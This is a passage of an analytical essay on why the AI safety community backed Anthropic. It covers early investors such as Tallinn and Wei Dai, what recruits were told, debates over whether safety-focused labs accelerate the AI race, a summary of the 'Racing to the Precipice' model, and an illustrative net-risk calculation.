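On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project that would probably involve more research and less product development. The project had no public name or strategy, so people who cared about AI safety could react only to who was leaving.

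LessWrong readers followed the departures in the comments on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Someone asked what the new project was, and others listed who else had left, including Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, and Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability. One commenter took the departures as a sign that OpenAI was worse for AI risk than they had thought, and was waiting to see what Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher there, would do. When Christiano left too, another reader asked what alignment research OpenAI had left, and learned that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it. A later commenter estimated that 90% of the people discussed in the thread now worked at Anthropic.

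These readers were judging OpenAI, and hardly anyone in the thread discussed whether the world needed another company building large models, because nobody outside knew this was the plan. Anthropic began with the goodwill its founders had earned as individuals.

Their record was more mixed than that goodwill implied. Amodei led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then directed the company's research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made the company famous. In early 2023 a forum writer described Anthropic's founders as people who had led safety and policy at OpenAI. One commenter called this misleading at best, another answered that it was simply true, and both had a point. Anthropic had been open about both kinds of work in its 2021 funding announcement, which credited the team with GPT-3 and with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early safety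 paper.

### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists four other investors. Two were funders from the AI safety community: Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker now called Polaris Ventures. The others were James McClave, a businessman, and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive.

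Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led Anthropic's second funding round in 2022. He bought $500 million of non-voting shares in the $580 million round. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried's stake shows how much of Anthropic's early money came from people connected with effective altruism, but it is little evidence of how carefully anyone had considered the case for the company.

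Moskovitz's reasons for investing are known mostly second-hand. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, advised him to invest. According to one LessWrong writer, Moskovitz sincerely believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. When the writer asked several employees about this at a social event, some said the company had never made such a commitment, though it might have been what the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. If this account is right, one of Anthropic's most important early backers believed the company was more restrained than some of its employees did.

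### Tallinn's case for investing

Of the early investors, Tallinn has given the fullest explanation of why he invested. He published it on LessWrong in 2025, in reply to an essay arguing that the AI safety community should never have helped Anthropic start. He often hears the objection that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it, and his answer has three parts.

He first argues that Anthropic's founders would have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and in most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thinks his critics are wrong to imply that AI would not happen, or would happen much more slowly, if he kept his money.

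Tallinn's second reason is that the returns pay for safety work. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, and pointed out that he gives more when he is richer. Third, he said his donations are needed most if AI progresses quickly. Shares in AI companies should also do well in that case, so the investment works as a kind of insurance.

Tallinn also conceded that he had hesitated at the time because investing might signal approval of the company. He had a call about it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the most pessimistic people in the field. He granted that being able to point to "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. Asked whether the safety work his money supported had made up for what the companies had developed, he agreed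 that it was hard to know even whether the overall effect was good or bad. He said the same problem regularly comes up in the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money. A world in which he had declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him, but he allowed that a difference might still appear.

This is a respectable answer by the standards set out earlier for examining a warning. Tallinn restates the objection fairly, concedes part of it, and says he asked likely opponents for their views before deciding. Its weakness is that it dates from 2025, so it can't show how much weight he gave each consideration in 2021, when nobody could know how valuable the shares would become.

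Tallinn's argument uses only one of the four premises in Anthropic's own case, inevitability, and applies it to a funding round. It doesn't depend on Anthropic being careful, so it would also justify investing in a lab he thought harmful, as long as others were eager to fund it. His investment is therefore poor evidence that he believed in Anthropic's strategy, although many people presumably took it as a sign that he did.

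Tallinn did have some faith in the founders. He thinks they accepted money from people like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to have much influence on their early strategy. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the money was replaceable. If venture capitalists would have made Anthropic more commercial, then it mattered who invested. Tallinn can then claim some credit for the company's early restraint, but he also has to accept some responsibility for what his investment made possible.

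### Those who declined

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, turned down the same opportunity. By his account, also from 2025, Anthropic invited him and a number of other people from the rationalist and effective altruist circles to invest in its first round at a valuation of $1 billion. He refused because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also didn't want a financial interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

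Dai suspected that Anthropic wanted these investors for the implicit endorsement. He considered whether the founders instead wanted to be accountable to people who worried about catastrophe, but the terms didn't fit that explanation. As he recalls, small investors would have bought in through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools their money and holds the shares. Its manager, who was not known for worrying much about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Dai heard that this was common among start-ups and accepted that, but noted that other arrangements would have let the investors vote for themselves.

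Someone asked Dai for proof that he had declined for this reason and not because the deal looked unattractive. The earliest evidence he could point to was a comment from 2023. He said he had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from a private document, and thought it bad manners to discuss it in public until its ideas were widely known. That is plausible, but it means the account of his refusal, like that of Tallinn's investment, relies on later testimony.

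Tallinn treated Dai's refusal as a serious challenge to his own policy. He said the criticism was fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, under which people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Although one investor staying away changes nothing, a group of like-minded investors staying away might change a lot. Dai, however, doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to work, and he relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

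Another forum member told Dai that he could have invested and said publicly that he did not endorse the company. This member argued that a small stake would have made no difference and that purity for its own sake wasn't healthy. A critic of Anthropic replied that early investors make much more difference than later ones. The critic thought most of the company's early talent joined because safety people seemed to endorse it, so the endorsement was a large part of what made the company valuable. The critic added that an investor who called the company bad for the world would probably be left out of future rounds, and that owning shares would give investors a financial reason not to support regulation that might lower the price.

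The claim about recruits is the important one. If it is true, Anthropic's early backers gave it something venture capitalists could not, and a new company can replace an investor's money more easily than the good opinion of the people it wants to hire. But nobody has shown how many early employees cared who the investors were, and Tallinn says the effect is unclear.

Investors who believe Tallinn's second argument also have to find good uses for the profits. Another reader asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return the reader estimated at 350 times the original stake. Dai said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he can fund without risking harm. He gave Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse.

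### Recruits and what they were told

By June 2021, AI Business counted eleven former OpenAI employees at Anthropic, including the Amodeis, and the company was advertising for more researchers and engineers. Its headcount doubled three times in its first two years. Christiano did not join as an employee, but in 2023 he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to appoint some of its directors. Having so many familiar names involved recommended Anthropic to young researchers deciding where to work.

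Anthropic gave outsiders little other information about its plans. It published its first long statement of strategy in March 2023, almost two years after its first funding round. It explained the delay by saying that its motto had been "show, don't tell" and that it had concentrated on publishing research. Before that statement, outsiders relied on interviews, such as the Amodeis' 2022 podcast, and on what employees told them.

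Shortly before that statement appeared, a forum writer considering an operations job at Anthropic published an account of the company's strategy, based largely on conversations with staff. They had given the writer the research-access argument and the financial case for selling products, and the writer understood that Anthropic wanted to be one of the top players, with models comparable to those of OpenAI and DeepMind. Some readers found most of this reasonable but wanted to know why the safety work required the largest models, or why the company had to be a top player instead of just using big models for research. One was surprised that Anthropic had engaged with such questions in public less than OpenAI or DeepMind had.

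Another reader asked what would happen if staff began to argue that the company shouldn't be advancing AI at all. The writer had the impression that Anthropic would change direction if the arguments were credible, but nobody had tested this yet, and the people who chose to work there probably already agreed with its premises. This makes employees' confidence weaker evidence for the strategy, even though they know more than outsiders do.

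Some supporters expected Anthropic not to lead the AI race. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the company's March 2023 statement, said an employee had told them that Anthropic wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. The commenter thought this might be a reasonable strategy but was still sceptical about its effect on the race. This is hearsay, but it matches what Amodei had said publicly a year earlier.

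At least one early employee, who joined in 2021, later said they had written down before joining what would make them leave, and had added to the list as new issues arose. Their examples were a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. They had also resolved not to count their pay or the donations they had pledged as a reason to stay. Few supporters have made an advance commitment of this kind. But the employee kept the full list private, and several of its conditions depend on personal judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has met one.

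### How supporters answered the first critics

Public criticism became easier to see around the time Claude was released, in early 2023. An anonymous writer posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter doubted that the post was needed, since people at Anthropic were probably already thinking about such considerations. Another disliked the post but thought somebody should write a better one, because many newcomers to AI safety viewed Anthropic favorably by default because of its association with effective altruism. The writer also came to dislike the post and deleted most of it, but insisted that the issue was important.

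The first reply is unexamined by the earlier standard, since it doesn't address whether releasing Claude was wise. But it is one comment on a post that even its author thought poor, so it can't represent the community. The other comment is better evidence because its writer reported at the time that people were forming a good opinion of Anthropic before they had looked at its strategy.

*Call to demand answers from Anthropic about joining the AI race* got a more substantial hearing. One participant said that their view depended on whether Anthropic had joined an arms race, and asked for the evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, pointed them to the account based on interviews with staff. The post compared Anthropic's reasoning to developing a deadly disease as fast as possible in order to be safe from it. This comparison skips the main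 question, since Anthropic argues that others are developing the disease regardless. Another commenter noted that grant-makers in the field often ask whether a grant might do more harm than good. So the community was used to asking whether well-meant projects backfire, and some of its members were asking this about Anthropic.

In a passage that Matuschak reproduced in notes last updated in April 2023, Habryka summarised Anthropic's plan as being the good guys, doing a lot of work on capabilities to earn a seat at the table, and then behaving more reasonably than everyone else there. He did not think the plan was doomed, but he objected that it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, whose character he said he could judge only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, the community was just "adding another player to an AI arms race."

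This was a specific warning from a well-known member of the community, months after FTX's collapse had embarrassed many people who had vouched for Bankman-Fried. It also challenged the premises, unlike the doubts that Johnson's advisers were allowed to express. Habryka kept his standing and went on criticising the company, which is evidence against the kind of pressure on dissenters that Janis described, but his case doesn't show that people who had already invested or accepted jobs reconsidered.

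### Three kinds of support

Supporting Anthropic can mean endorsing its founding, doing safety research there or helping to make its models more capable. People who argue about the community's support often treat these as one position, although each needs a different justification.

People can work on safety at Anthropic without endorsing its founding, which would depend on a view of what would have happened without the company. A researcher can regret that Anthropic exists and still think that an alignment team with access to strong models is a good place to be useful. One former employee wrote that it was "totally plausible" that Anthropic's net impact was negative, adding that the same was true of almost any significant actor in a complex situation.

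Career advice from 80,000 Hours is mainly evidence of support for safety work. Critics have accused the organization of steering talented engineers to Anthropic even as the company became more commercial. In 2025 a forum member replied to one critic that the Anthropic roles on the 80,000 Hours job board all seemed at least vaguely related to safety or alignment, and the critic accepted the correction. The forum member still thought that a few of the jobs, such as one in "alignment fine-tuning", would probably help only by making Anthropic more powerful. An adviser can list a safety job without claiming that the company should exist, but readers who see Anthropic on a list of good places to work may well take it that way, and thousands of people learn from such lists what the field respects.

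A job labelled as alignment work may still advance capabilities. When the prospective operations employee published their account in early 2023, one commenter suggested that even people who opposed advancing AI might apply for an alignment role. Others warned against assuming that a role was good because it had "alignment" in the title. They wanted applicants to ask whether they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, and thought that many people took jobs where the answer was predictably no. The company can also move staff between alignment and capabilities work after hiring them.

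Working on capabilities at Anthropic needs the strongest justification of the three, because the worker is directly doing what critics object to. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin is a committed opponent of the company and gave no source for the number. If he is roughly right, these employees' decisions depend more than anyone else's on Anthropic's argument being true, because by their own standards they should otherwise be doing something else.

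Some defenders think that safety-minded people should take such jobs at any lab. They argue that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses, less worried people will do the work, and the delay will be too short to make up for the loss. This argument is reasonable for one additional engineer at a large company, but much weaker for the founders of a new lab, whose decision created the jobs. One person who makes the argument conceded that Anthropic's leaders had significantly sped up AI development.

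### How widespread was the support?

No representative survey seems to have measured the AI safety community's opinion of Anthropic during these years, so the extent of its support has to be inferred from money, jobs and posts. These overrepresent people who are visible and committed. An investor or a new employee leaves a record, while a researcher who quietly declined an offer usually doesn't. Dai's refusal became public only because he mentioned it.

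The closest thing to a direct measure of this support came in March 2024, soon after Anthropic released Claude 3, when *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* let LessWrong readers agree or disagree with a list of statements and add their own. One read, "I think Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation." Others concerned whether Anthropic had brought superintelligent AI closer and whether its staff had promised not to push the frontier. The poll's stated purpose was to find topics worth debating. It had no defined sample, and people voted publicly, where colleagues and possible employers could see. One commenter noticed that many people had disagreed with the statement "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk", which suggests that many participants were not very worried about that release, but not necessarily that they approved of the company.

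Small changes in wording affected people's answers. One statement said that Anthropic staff had told prospective employees and funders that the company was committed not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier with a product launch. Its author had initially left out "meaningfully", and one reader switched from no to yes after it was added.

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, came closer to separating the kinds of support, though it did not name Anthropic. Readers placed themselves on a scale that included working as a safety employee at a "safer lab", doing so at a "less safe lab", and investing in AI companies. The main question, about how fast AI should develop, drew only 39 votes. The median respondent thought that working on AI safety inside a lab was acceptable and that the world should pause AI if a particular event or threshold were reached.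 One respondent, Jason, accepted safety jobs at a safer lab, was unsure about a less safe one and rejected investing. He added that the poll asked what was permissible, which might not be the best thing to do.

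## Do safety-focused labs speed up the AI race?

People who object to investing in Anthropic or working there usually argue that it speeds up the AI race, and they can point to precedents. DeepMind's founders, who started the company in 2010, feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly to keep Google from controlling the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI. The Barrington Hills Observer (2023) described founders who claimed that they alone had the morals and skill to keep AI from endangering humanity. After disputes, they split off to form new labs, and each split added competition that pushed the companies to go faster.

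Three labs are too few to establish a rule, and a list of famous labs omits any that stayed small. But OpenAI is hard to dismiss as an example, because it had safety among its founding aims and then began the commercial race by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's supporters reply that OpenAI's leaders stopped taking the dangers seriously, and that Anthropic exists for this reason. That is a reason to expect Anthropic to behave better, but it does not answer the critics' main objection that even a well-behaved lab can make its rivals go faster.

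### Pressure on release dates

A company that expects a competitor to launch first has a reason to launch early. The best-documented example involves the first Claude, which Anthropic held back in 2022 to avoid triggering a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", which officials had considered launching alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman, who told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

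If this account is right, Anthropic helped start the race it was trying to avoid just by having a chatbot that others had heard about, and ChatGPT came out three or four months early. But Reuters' sources were anonymous and spoke more than three years later, while the two companies were competing to go public. An earlier account, Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, also reports that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4, but doesn't name the rivals. It adds that the executives wanted users' feedback on an older model to improve the new one. The executives might have hurried because of Google even without Anthropic.

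Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it did not cause the big acceleration of late 2022. He thought Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He was right that Anthropic had launched nothing, but OpenAI was reportedly reacting to rumours about what Anthropic had, which his defence does not address. He may not have known about those rumours.

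The best reply to this charge is that launching a product earlier does not necessarily bring powerful AI sooner. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of a 2020 model, so releasing it early did not in itself advance the research. It mattered because of the money and attention that followed, and some company would probably have launched a popular chatbot within months anyway.

Launching a model early does more harm if the company cuts safety work to do it. In *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, Riggs (2024) considered what OpenAI might cut to release its next model three months early. He thought OpenAI was unlikely to skimp on training, because the model had to beat Claude 3, but that it might cut product testing or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Riggs didn't expect the next model to be dangerous enough for this to matter much, but he worried that OpenAI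 would get used to testing less and later release a model that was dangerous.

Anthropic has also reacted to OpenAI. Reuters reported that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, said people now expect each company to follow the other's releases. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have had Google to respond to, but probably not a close competitor in every one of these products.

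### Money and talent

Anthropic may also bring money and people into AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion by May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*. Its reputation for safety might attract engineers who would refuse to improve models at any other lab.

Defenders reply that Anthropic mostly diverts resources from other AI developers. In a 2024 LessWrong debate, one of them guessed that venture capitalists would otherwise have funded an AI start-up that cared less about safety, and that Google would have spent its money on its own models, which would make every dollar Google gives Anthropic an improvement. Their opponent doubted that Anthropic had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Later events favour the opponent, since by June 2026 OpenAI was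 hoping to go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion.

The reply is stronger for computing power, at least in the short run. If chip makers are selling everything they can produce, each chip Anthropic uses is unavailable to another company. DW reported that Anthropic has used the Colossus data centre of Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Over several years, however, high demand gives chip makers a reason to build more factories. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, and Anthropic is one of the customers paying for that growth.

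The diversion reply is strongest for Anthropic's first employees, most of whom were already building large models at OpenAI. It is hard to say whether splitting them between two companies slowed the work by duplicating effort or sped it up through competition.

### Spread of techniques

Riggs described three ways rivals might learn from a careful lab's successes. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design by sending it queries, and employees can talk to friends at other labs or go to work for them. Researchers can also learn that something is possible and guess how to do it. Riggs thought this last route was the most likely and gave OpenAI as an example. Its GPT models write one word after another, so it was a surprise when OpenAI offered a version that could fill a gap in the middle of a text. An outside observer guessed that OpenAI had rearranged its training documents to put the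 missing passage at the end. Riggs estimated that leaks from Claude 3 would, at worst, bring powerful AI about three months closer.

Competitors also use Anthropic's products. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude*. In June 2026 Anthropic also complained to a US Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to extract Claude's capabilities illicitly. If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, it can't keep its advances to itself by declining to publish them.

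Defenders can answer that techniques would spread among the other labs anyway, and that a lab at or behind the frontier has little to leak. The second argument was good in 2024. Claude 3 came out a year after GPT-4, and Riggs guessed that it contained no advance OpenAI lacked. The argument is weaker now that Anthropic's models often lead the field.

### Reassurance

Critics also worry that if a company warns of catastrophe but keeps building, politicians will conclude that sensible people have the danger under control. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had done little to regulate AI, leaving the world to rely on the industry's self-regulation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported that arrangement and signed voluntary commitments. Riggs acknowledged a similar worry about AI companies, that if Anthropic's safety research doesn't work, others that copy it may feel safe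 when they are not.

Anthropic's defenders reply that it has done more to alarm politicians than to reassure them. TIME reported that Amodei told US senators in July 2023 that AI capable of "large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025, and that many people in the AI safety community found him more credible than other executives because he had held Claude back. In November 2026 he set out what AI legislation should contain in an essay, which Mowshowitz summarised in *AI #197* (2026) as a five-part vision.

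A company can lobby for laws and still make them seem less urgent, though. In 2024 one forum member suggested that Anthropic could avoid this while staying in the race by asking governments to enforce a worldwide pause, seeking agreements with other labs to slow down, and warning the public about job losses. In 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down but rejected a pause. It is nearly impossible to know whether Congress would have passed stricter laws if OpenAI and Google had been the only frontier companies, so this charge has the weakest evidence of any the critics make, even if the effect is large.

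### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could make labs careless. It assumes that several teams race to build the first powerful AI and that the first to succeed gains enormously.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking, because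 a team can raise its score by at most 1 by abandoning all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would benefit by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one lowers its own slightly.

- Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, however many rivals it has.
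- Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level.
- The cut makes a disaster more likely, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n.

The gain equals the loss when the safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. The chance of a disaster is one minus the safety level. An extra team therefore raises the danger, because each team still gains as much by cutting corners but is less likely to be the one whose AI fails.

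When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it takes too many precautions, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer. The second team stops gaining from this once the leader's safety level falls to its lead divided by e. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams shrinks the average lead and makes the winner less careful.

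With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If µ is 6 instead of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. Companies today are probably closest to the case where everyone knows all capabilities, because they publish test scores and hire each other's staff.

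Later work mostly supports the idea that competition makes developers careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a team that ignores safety moves faster at every step, so a careful team facing a careless one gets only small interim rewards while its rival takes the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a simplified race on human participants and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely. If that holds for companies, a lab that takes the lead may make its rivals less careful even if its own work is safe.

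### What a careful newcomer changes

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all teams want the same things and differ only in capability. A lab founded for safety reasons is supposed to be an exception, taking precautions that a self-interested competitor would not.

Suppose no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, with µ = 1 and e = 1. Two ordinary teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third ordinary team raises it to 67%. If the third team instead insists on total safety whatever the others do, a case the paper doesn't cover, the same method gives 49.9%. The careful team's precautions slow it down, so it wins only about 4% of the time. Disaster can't happen when it wins, but the other two teams respond to the extra competitor by lowering their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48, which almost cancels that benefit.

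In this version of the model, a perfectly careful newcomer does almost no harm and almost no good. To do good it would need an advantage that the model leaves out, such as being more capable than its rivals, losing less speed to its precautions, or getting other teams to copy them. Amodei's race to the top relies on the last two, since recruits drawn by good practices make safety less of a handicap. Whether rivals have copied Anthropic has to be settled by evidence, not by a race model. If the newcomer turns out to be an ordinary competitor, the model predicts the full harm, an increase from 50% to 67%.

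A newcomer can also change how much the teams mind losing to each other. Reuters reported that many OpenAI employees took Amodei's departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach, and in February 2026 the two men refused to join hands for a group photograph with the Indian prime minister. Yet their companies have run safety tests on each other's models before release, according to Fortune. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and, above all, encouraging teams to merge. They thought dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the two halves somehow forgot each other's capabilities. Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI and knew its capabilities well.

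The model doesn't represent calendar time, so it can show why competitors might cut corners but not whether powerful AI arrives sooner. It also assumes that the teams are already racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed when it decides whether to join the race.

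### An illustrative calculation

A supporter and a critic of Anthropic could agree about all of these effects and still disagree about whether the company does more good than harm. A simple sum with invented numbers shows why.

Net change in risk = a − q(r_O − r_A) − s

Here a is the risk that the careful lab adds by speeding up the race, and q is the chance that it displaces a careless lab as the first to build powerful AI. The risk of catastrophe is r_O if the careless lab is first and r_A if the careful one is. The gain from rivals copying the careful lab's standards is s. A negative result means the lab has made the world safer.

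Suppose that q = 0.2, r_O = 0.30, r_A = 0.25 and s = 0.01. Displacing the careless lab lowers risk by 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.01, and copied standards lower it by another 0.01. The lab therefore makes the world safer if acceleration adds less than two percentage points of risk (a < 0.02), and more dangerous if it adds more.

Changing a single assumption moves the break-even point:

| Assumption | Break-even a | Net change if a = 0.02 |
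|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.020 | 0 |
| Half the chance of displacing the careless lab (q = 0.1) | 0.015 | +0.005 |
| Careful lab only slightly safer (r_A = 0.28) | 0.014 | +0.006 |
| Rivals copy nothing (s = 0) | 0.010 | +0.010 |
| Rivals copy more (s = 0.03) | 0.040 | −0.020 |
| Careful lab much safer (r_A = 0.15) | 0.040 | −0.020 |

Nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within a percentage point, so a confident claim that Anthropic has been good or bad for the world is justified only if one of the terms is much larger than the rest. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards would barely help against a superintelligent system should set r_A close to r_O, in which case nearly all of Anthropic's benefit would have to come from other labs copying its standards. Someone who thinks a few extra months would be of little use for safety research should give a a small value.

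The terms also depend on each other, because a lab becomes more likely to be first mainly by moving faster, which increases a. With the original numbers, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers risk by only half a percentage point, so competing harder to achieve this does harm if the extra speed adds more risk than that. This is a problem for the argument that Anthropic should lead rather than keep up, unless leading greatly increases s.

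### What had Anthropic promised about the frontier?

Supporters who expected Anthropic to stay behind its rivals had good reason to think it would speed up the race only slightly, and its early releases fit that expectation. The anonymous poster who asked Anthropic not to release Claude had predicted that the release would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. But Claude came out a few months after ChatGPT, when that race was already under way, and both Claude and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4.

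The argument became much more serious in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that Opus, the largest version, outperformed its peers on most common tests. LessWrong readers asked whether this broke a promise not to advance the frontier, which Moskovitz and others believed Anthropic had made. One forum member, who had talked with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones to the public, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

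Nobody produced a public commitment by Anthropic not to advance the state of the art. An Anthropic employee wrote that, before joining, they had never had the impression that the company would hold back. They had understood its strategy as thinking carefully about each release. By 2024 the employee thought the plan was clearer, since the Responsible Scaling Policy let the company build and release whatever it could make safe enough. One critic replied that if the policy had replaced an earlier intention to hold back, Anthropic should have said so, because it had gained money and recruits from people who believed it had that intention.

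The critics also quoted a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that planned to stay behind would seem to have little reason to tell investors this. Defenders replied that Anthropic might have meant to get far ahead of newcomers while only keeping pace with OpenAI, which is a possible but strained reading of "anyone".

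Some forum members defended Claude 3 by arguing that it had not really advanced the frontier. One compared published scores and found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat Opus on every test with scores for both, though Opus probably led on a set of very hard science questions. But Anthropic told a reader who asked that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art, and that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond it. Supporters who were satisfied because they thought Claude 3 was not ahead therefore had reason to reconsider. The conflicting defences came from different people, so they aren't evidence that anyone changed their story, but they show that some supporters were defending a more restrained company than the one Anthropic described.

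Riggs thought that the release of Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner, but that OpenAI might invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead. He judged that the release was probably not harmful on balance. No insider account like the one about ChatGPT seems to have confirmed or refuted his prediction.

### How often has Anthropic led?

Whatever Anthropic intended, it has since led the field several times. At least three of its models have held the record on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2024. ProPakistani reported that the next was Claude Fable 5, with 161 points to the 160 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Bogaart and colleagues noted was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models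 would have predicted. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the same model also took first place on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A record score shows which lab was ahead, but not whether it made other labs go faster. The best score on Epoch's index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, a month after Claude 3 came out. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Anthropic turned to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's results, so the best-measured increase in the pace of AI is probably due more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. After Claude 3, other labs held the record until Fable 5.

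The record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. This supports the critics less directly, because such frequent changes suggest that no company has had a secure lead, and in the race model a company with a small lead can't be careful without risking that lead. Every company near the front, including Anthropic, has helped keep the leads small, but Anthropic is the one whose supporters hoped it would make the others safer.

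### What nobody can observe

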